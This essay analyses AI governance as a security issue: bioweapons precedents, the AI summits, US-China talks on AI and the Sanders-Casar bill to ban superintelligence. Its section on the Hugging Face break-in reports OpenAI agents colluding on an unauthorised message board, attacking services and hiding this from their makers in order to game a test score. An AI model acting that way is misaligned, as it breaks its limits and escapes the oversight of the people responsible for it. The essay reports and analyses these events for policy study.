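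The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many in an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

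This succeeded by some tests and failed by others. Governments adopted the convention, it has outlasted the Cold War, and its members have stayed. But nobody could enforce it, and one of its three official sponsors broke it on an enormous scale. It still did some good, because the American programme really ended and few governments now admit to wanting such weapons.

Conditions for an agreement were much better than in 1946. The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces and were trying to improve relations, the American military did not fight hard to keep its biological weapons, and Nixon cared little about them. But he gave them up for national reasons. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observed, countries renounced these weapons out of self-interest and negotiated the treaty afterwards, so a government can reach a cooperative result without putting humanity first.

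### AI up to 2022

Warnings that AI might threaten everyone reached a wide audience with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva the same year, and in 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter asking for a ban on weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control. The Geneva talks produced no treaty. They work by consensus, so any military power could block one.

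Meanwhile, governments were adopting the other account. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The American national security commission on AI was part of the response. Sears finished his dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians had thought much about AI, so he mostly studied the opening stage of the case.

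### How much the three cases can prove

Sears's three conditions, each either favourable or unfavourable, can combine in eight ways, and his three cases could cover at most three of them. In 1946 all the conditions favoured rivalry, and by 1972 most favoured agreement, so the two historical cases can't show which condition mattered or whether all three did. Sears also chose the cases and judged their outcomes alone, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows how much such judgments can vary.

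A simpler explanation is that states may give up a technology when it is not worth much to them. Biological weapons added little for a country with a nuclear arsenal, whereas the atomic bomb was the most valuable weapon. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also fits, because no army needed those chemicals and industry was developing substitutes. If this explanation is right, AI is unusually hard to restrict whatever campaigners call it, because governments want it for their armies and economies and nobody has a substitute.

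Sears's theory can survive this objection in a weaker form. American officials thought biological weapons nearly useless, while Soviet officials in the same years thought the same germs worth building a vast secret industry around. A weapon's value depends partly on what leaders believe and who advises them, which are two of Sears's conditions.

Other papers identify different obstacles. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers keep their weapons partly for ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, because a country that sees itself as a nuclear power would lose part of its identity by disarming. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that every attempt to unite the world against nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They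 link these failures to time, since anyone who warns of extinction is asking people to think of humanity's future as something that could end. Neither explanation rules out Sears's, but each would lead a campaigner to try something else. For example, better relations between Washington and Beijing might do little to sway a government whose self-image depends on leading in AI.

### Who gets to speak for humanity

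In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) criticise Sears's (2020) proposal for a security policy centred on the survival of humankind. They argue that somebody has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and what everyone must do about it, and that this will usually be whoever is already powerful. States have often justified wars and interventions as a defence of human life. A policy in humanity's name could be the work of "a global security elite" that leaves the existing hierarchy in place.

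Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treated risk-based framing as the milder choice, but Hobson and Corry think it becomes dangerous when people combine it with the emergency logic of security. A government can defeat a threat but can never quite eliminate a risk, so the exceptional measures could continue indefinitely. Their example is Bostrom's argument that a sufficiently dangerous technology might require surveilling everyone on the planet. For AI, a government might start by licensing the largest training runs and end by monitoring every computer that could run a model.

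The Baruch Plan shows that the complaint about power is reasonable. To the Soviet government, an authority acting for all mankind looked like a way for the one country with atomic bombs to supervise the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was openly unequal, since it allowed five countries to keep their weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any. A treaty that let only American and Chinese companies train the most powerful models would raise the same objection in India or Brazil.

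Hobson and Corry do not deny that the dangers exist, and their objection is best read as an argument about how to write an agreement. Outsiders can check whether obligations are equal, whether inspectors visit every signatory's data centres, and whether smaller countries have a vote. National securitization offers no such checks, since each great power openly puts itself first. Sears's theory also depends on rival powers agreeing, not on a single authority speaking for the species. The worry about surveillance is harder to answer, and any emergency measure would need at least a time limit.

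### Summits from Bletchley to Paris

A year after Sears defended his dissertation, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China, and his predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it. They promised to keep talking and to study the risks, but did not agree to any limits on AI.

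The table follows the two countries through the main declarations since then.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

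The summit hosts also shifted the focus away from safety. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit, but France called the one in February 2025 an "action" summit, and India chose "impact". In Paris, Vice President Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States and Britain signed after declining to sign the one in Paris, was voluntary and focused more on spreading the benefits of AI than on catastrophe. At the earlier summit in Seoul, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, had made a more specific promise to publish plans for managing severe risks.

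The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 returned to safety. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows that they were concerned about loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone promises to share information about serious incidents. Under such an arrangement, governments might have had a common way to classify the attack on Hugging Face and alert each other.

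Many of the promises in the Paris Call leave signatories room not to act. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will only explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the call lacks teeth.

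The published lists of signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine companies and nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Canada. According to a Canadian statement reported in Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed, and others may still join. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American labs, did sign.

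The Paris Call names no enemy, so it avoids the quarrel over who is threatening whom. That probably made it easier for middle-sized countries to join. But it did not attract the two governments with the most advanced AI industries, which are the ones that matter in Sears's theory.

### How Beijing talks about AI

Chinese leaders, like American politicians, face a choice between fearing a rival power and fearing AI, though American politicians often speak as if only their side had to choose. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied how Chinese officials talk about AI and concluded that the central government was turning it into a security matter to mobilise domestic groups, including local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Officials could draw on old anxieties about technological backwardness and on the Communist Party's concern for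 its own hold on power, and tension with other great powers added to both. Zeng warned that this approach could make Chinese AI inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the industry it was meant to strengthen.

Later official texts contain both of Sears's accounts, sometimes in the same speech. In an April 2025 address to the Politburo on AI, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI's risks, and for self-reliance in chips and software. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and revised a year later lists AI escaping human control as a possible risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official can call for more *anquan* without specifying whether the danger is a faulty model, a foreign spy or a domestic critic.

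Abroad, Beijing presents itself as the defender of countries that the West leaves out. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, clearly referring to American chip controls. In 2025 Beijing proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, probably to be based in Shanghai. Its position resembles Hobson and Corry's objection, but Beijing also has ambitions of its own. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source models.

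China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes. It gives foreign researchers a point of contact, but it is not a regulator, and as its name suggests, it works on AI development as well as safety.

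Americans have a reason to be wary of Xi's appeals, since a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the country ahead. The Soviet Union was behind in 1946, when Gromyko asked the Americans to destroy their bombs first. But a self-interested offer can still be worthwhile, and a government that is behind may also fear the technology. One way to find out is to propose obligations that would burden that government too, such as inspections of its own data centres.

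### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts on AI then produced little until 2026. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing.

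By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several American labs had called for slower development. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks were part of a round of trade negotiations, and Xinhua described them as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026).

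In Washington later that week, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump was resisting curbs on the technology at the time. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but late that Friday the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

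The two governments used different terms for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Beijing welcomed the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

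Two months later, the channel's purpose was still vague. Neither government has explained publicly which incidents require a call, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If a Chinese company lost control of AI agents that then attacked an American bank, for example, a prompt call might persuade Washington that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. Before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

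At that summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global rules that could stifle AI, and Xi asked for coordination to keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day Bessent announced a more substantial result, an agreement between the two leaders to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

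In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent worded the principle loosely, applying it first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. The first version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it if a human had ordered the attack. Both versions go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but neither includes a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same defect, and software is even easier to hide than a vaccine plant.

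Bessent used both of Sears's accounts in that interview. He praised the agreement on human control, then said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened limits on China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. He saw no contradiction, saying that the promise about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

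The two sides probably could agree on an alert channel and a promise to keep humans involved because neither measure requires either government to train a smaller model or give up any chips. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline that likewise required neither side to give up weapons. Within two months they had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so a modest arrangement can come before a real limit. But the missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev personally, and Trump has shown little comparable fear of AI in his public remarks.

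Personal relations between Trump and Xi may help for a while. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But an understanding that depends on two men would not survive a change of leader, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trade is a more immediate obstacle, because the US-China tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

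## The campaign to ban superintelligence

Unlike the officials who met in Shenzhen, who wanted to manage advanced AI, a campaign in the United States wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The campaigners name AI itself as the enemy, and their coalition spans a wider political range than any other in AI politics, from the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders. In September 2026, Sanders introduced a bill to enact their demand. Neither of its lead sponsors is a Republican, and by early December it had not advanced.

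### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote the letter's warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". None of the leading labs paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

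The Center for AI Safety followed in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Signing committed them to little, because the statement did not say what anyone should do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the danger exaggerated and did not sign. Nor did some researchers who study present harms such as biased algorithms, because they thought talk of extinction drew attention from those harms. The statement did reach governments. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis and colleagues note.

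In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a statement that asked for much more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too. So did Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, on the left. Other signatories included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a co-founder of Apple, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign.

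| Text | What it asked for | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | None signed |
| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk as a priority | All three signed |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until science and the public are ready | None signed |

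The lab chiefs signed only one of the three texts, and the texts' demands explain this better than their choice of enemy, which was the same in all three. The chiefs would agree that AI might kill everyone if they were not also asked to stop building it. The labs responded to California's bills in much the same way, resisting liability but accepting disclosure.

The politicians and celebrities who signed in 2025 also gave up little. Bannon and Rice do not build AI, and neither has a vote in Congress. Their signatures show that people with very different politics can share a fear of superintelligence, but are weak evidence that legislators from both parties would vote for a ban, let alone fund its enforcement.

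### One stage, two policies on China

By September 2026 the fear had spread well beyond the signatories of open letters. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at the company, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other.

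Sanders and Bannon both criticized the AI companies. Sanders told the labs' chief executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who want serious safeguards. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Both positions fit the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding companies accountable.

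They disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party and sell it no chips. The event therefore included both of Sears's accounts of the danger, humanity against a technology and one nation against another. The disagreement affects the ban because, if the United States stops building superintelligence, somebody has to make sure China stops too. Sanders would do that with inspections that Beijing accepts. Bannon would try to make China unable to build superintelligence, which gives Beijing no reason to accept inspectors.

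Curi reports that most speakers agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be. Beissinger describes the protesters in Kyiv in much the same way, though the coalition to ban superintelligence only needs to agree on a single prohibition.

### What the bill would do

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published its text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, so neither lead sponsor is a Republican.

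Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban two kinds of AI system. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the first as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

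The word "match" extends the summary's definition to systems that only equal people, which the industry calls artificial general intelligence, a step short of superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as general intelligence. If he was right, the summary's definition would have covered a product already on sale. Press accounts of the text published three weeks later mention only systems that exceed human ability, so the sponsors may have narrowed the definition.

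The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A lab whose model designed much of its successor would break the law by keeping that model on its own computers, even if no customer ever used it.

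The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before developing a system and need approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department, which would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which normally means the government dissolves them. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries against superintelligence, backed by measures such as export controls.

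Some people who work at the labs support a ban. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. As with SB 1047, some employees wanted a stricter law than their employers did.

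### Why the platform did not become a cross-party bill

At the assembly Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and neither progressive nor conservative. The bill he published eight days later is much easier to identify as progressive. It would create a federal department with power over an entire industry, which few Republicans would vote for whatever they thought of AI. At the assembly he had also called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", and in June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. A Republican who feared superintelligence would have had to accept the department, the tax and the criticism of Trump to join him.

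The sponsors also presented the ban as a test for Democrats. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they see it as a top priority for the party's potential presidential candidates as well as for Congress. That may help Sanders win over his own side before 2028, but it gives Republican candidates a reason to oppose the ban. Trump had given them another the day before the bill came out, when he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

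Bannon could not make up for this. He has a large audience but no seat in Congress, and neither he nor Beck could secure a Republican co-sponsor simply by appearing at events or signing a statement with people on the left. The preemption fight went differently because governors and state legislators, who had their own powers to defend, pressured Republican senators.

Republicans do not seem to have stayed away from the ban because it raised fears about AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI, including for signs of superintelligence. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, a Democrat and a Republican in the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed voluntary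 standards, as Common Dreams reported. The FRONTIER Act also had sponsors from both parties. These proposals involve testing, disclosure or voluntary measures, and none would permanently forbid a kind of AI. A few bills do not prove that the demand for a ban kept Republicans away, but in each case members of both parties agreed on something milder.

A simpler explanation is that Sanders and Casar never expected to pass this version. They published it six weeks before an election, while their opponents controlled Congress. Legislators often introduce such bills to stake out a position and attract supporters for later, and this one has done reasonably well by that measure. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals, according to Curi's *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (2026).

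Casar has since suggested a narrower bill that might win Republican votes. It would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. He proposed it in November, just after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This "skinny bill" would need no new department and would leave most existing uses of AI alone. But the labs would probably fight it hardest, because it would forbid the use of AI that is now speeding up their research.

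On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. No vote followed, and Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one. In securitization theory, this was an odd securitizing move because, apart from the pause, Sanders asked for the tools of ordinary regulation: a department, a set of rules and a system of permits.

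Sanders's bill has been with Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee since September. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it under a Democratic majority. He is due to chair a different committee, on health, education, labour and pensions, where he can hold hearings on AI.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

The campaign's best evidence is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

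Sanders and Casar read this as AI escaping human control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In this account the agents are the actors, who found each other, cooperated and kept it from their makers. On this view, a more capable group might do something far worse, so the remedy is to stop building such systems.

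California's attorney general blamed the same event on OpenAI. In a suit filed in November, he argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of the company's inadequate safeguards. In his account, the agents are dangerous, but the company is responsible for containing them, as an owner is for a dangerous dog. A court can order better safeguards and impose penalties.

The two accounts can both be true, but arguing for one can weaken the other. The more convincingly a prosecutor shows that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the attack, the more it looks like bad management, which a careful company could avoid. That weakens the case for a ban, since campaigners want to show that even careful companies cannot control these systems. If the campaigners succeed, OpenAI can more easily say that nobody could have known. Arguing that a company may be negligent for running an experiment it cannot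 contain avoids this conflict, because the agents' unpredictability then counts against the company.

An earlier attack supports the negligence account. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before. If OpenAI knew about that attack at the time, it could not easily claim to have been surprised in July.

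METR found that the agents were pursuing a test score, not plotting against humanity, which does not fully support either side. The agents still did a fair amount of what people who worry about superintelligence have long warned about. These people argue that a capable system can be dangerous without malice, because it may break rules, gather resources and deceive people to reach even a trivial goal.

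OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". That phrase is much closer to the first account than the second, because it describes an alarming event that everyone should learn from and leaves out who was responsible.

### Who gains from the alarm

Several critics on the left think that fear of AI helps the companies that build it. Wimbish and Dayen call mass panic the worst setting for making sound policy and suggest looking at the labs' accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums on training, and a slowdown would save them money. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others, but if all the leading labs slowed down together, each would keep its position. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals. In the September essay asking for a slower pace, Amodei suggested that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate, and Wimbish and Dayen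 see signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to regulate themselves.

Wimbish and Dayen question the need for panic when the government could use existing laws. Two months later, California did roughly what they wanted.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Ireland, makes the broader charge that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate power into puzzles about future machines. He says the people who warn most loudly are building the systems they warn about, which lets them pose as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who deserve the money, light regulation and authority to deal with the danger because they alone understand it. He also argues that a machine that does not exist gets more attention than warehouse workers whose movements are tracked by an algorithm.

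O'Sullivan's charge fits the 2023 statement well. Three chief executives signed that warning of extinction, which required nothing of them and made their products sound immensely powerful. The charge fits the 2025 statement much less well, since a company that profits from alarm should have been glad to sign, and none of the three executives did. O'Sullivan also complains that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Campaigners for a ban ask that same question, so their position is close to his on this point.

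The argument about attention is also hard to apply to Sanders, because he has campaigned on job losses, data centres and corporate money for more than a year and raised them again in his December speech. It is stronger against his choice of sources. To show that the danger is real, he cites Amodei, Musk and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, yet he calls the men who run such companies oligarchs. He answers that their warnings are confessions. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control," he told reporters, it would be irresponsible to let them continue. A warning may instead be advertising, and it is more credible when the chief executive who gives it goes on to support a rule that would cost his company money.

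Bareis and colleagues examine the quality of the evidence in academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two databases, read 110 papers that looked relevant and kept 81. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons between AI and the human mind, and little about the companies, infrastructure and politics that any dangerous AI would depend on. This is a useful criticism of that literature, but a badly argued claim can still be true. The review also left out preprints and technical reports, where much of the research on AI misbehaviour appears. They ran their search in September 2024, so they could not consider later cases of agents breaking out of a test.

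### Whether the bill bans AI already in use

The most specific objection comes from the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill forbids any system that can automate AI research or get round restrictions to hack into computers, and its sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would therefore outlaw the models that frontier labs have now. The article adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

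Casar has replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has praised the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. The plan to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities also suggests that a lab might keep a model after altering it. Removal works better for some capabilities than for others. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with nerve agents, but a model that writes excellent code can almost by definition speed up AI research, and it is hard to see how anyone would remove that ability without making the model worse at coding.

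The sponsors have a better reply, though it concedes the point. They believe current models are already too dangerous, so a bill that did not cover them would not address the problem. They also argue that the companies had already promised this themselves. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its systems became too dangerous, OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. Each company had kept the right to decide when its promise applied, and the bill would take that right away.

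ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, objects that a permanent ban would give up the faster medical research and lower prices for families that more capable AI could bring. Sanders has not really answered this objection. In December he allowed that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, then said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as quoted in Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). That rule is reasonable when a mistake could be fatal and cannot be undone, but it supports a long pause better than a permanent ban, because a pause also prevents the catastrophe and leaves room to change course if the fears turn out to be wrong.

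### People who share the fear and reject the ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, reached that conclusion on the day of the announcement. He had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, and in his 2026 piece *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* he accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. He still opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and the United States would impose it alone.

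The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also declined to endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that he wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

| | A permanent US ban | A temporary pause | A deal with Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
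| Sanders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus | No | Possibly | Objects to the US acting alone |
| Steinhauser | Not endorsed | Not stated | Yes |
| Bannon | Signed the 2025 call for a prohibition | Not stated | Wants to cut China off |

These four people would all sign a statement that superintelligence is dangerous, but only one clearly supports the bill. The 2025 statement avoided most of their disagreements because it did not say who would enforce the prohibition or whether America should go first. A bill has to settle both questions, and any answer will lose some supporters.

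Sanders answers the objection about acting alone by citing Ronald Reagan, a fierce anticommunist who negotiated nuclear limits with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports a treaty, which Steinhauser also wants. It gives less support to a pause that starts before any treaty exists, because Reagan kept his missiles until the Soviets agreed to destroy theirs.

### An enemy with no voters

AI is an unusual enemy because politicians can name it without having to offend anyone, and it can't vote or retaliate through diplomacy or trade. A senator who names China antagonises the government whose signature a treaty needs, and one who names the labs antagonises companies that can spend millions against her. Naming AI carries almost no political risk, which is largely why Bannon and Rice could sign the same statement.

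Naming a machine as the enemy becomes a problem when someone drafts the law, because no court can fine or imprison software. The penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act therefore fall on companies and the people who work for them. A coalition that formed against a machine ends up opposing OpenAI and Google, which have lobbyists, employees and shareholders. Many voters also want what AI might give them, and ITIF speaks for some of them, the patients and families who might have benefited without a ban.

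The companies can also join the side of humanity, which they cannot do when they are the named enemy. Their leaders did so in 2023, and again in November 2026 by arguing with each other. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe people will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Wang both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

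Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that letting it drive a car is different from letting it govern a country. Anthropic added that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it also shows how little anyone commits to by adopting the slogan. A company can favour human control and still let AI approve loans, choose medical treatments or design the next AI, because each of these can count as a task rather than as government. The quarrel was probably sincere in part, since people at the labs do disagree about how much to entrust to their systems. But rival businesses were also competing over which was the better friend of humanity, and none of them had to build less to take part. The 2025 statement had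 been a harder test of the same commitment, and neither Altman nor Amodei had signed it.

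## How voters respond to each of the three adversaries

Neither lead sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence is a Republican, but Republican voters are about as likely as Democratic voters to say that companies should not build AI they can't control. Fights in Congress therefore don't reliably show how the public reacts when someone names China, AI or the labs as the enemy.

The cleanest test would be to describe the same law to three random groups of voters, naming a different adversary to each. The law could be a rule requiring labs to protect their models' weights. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Pollsters have asked different people about different policies in different words, so comparisons between the three adversaries are rough.

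### What voters would give up to stay ahead of China

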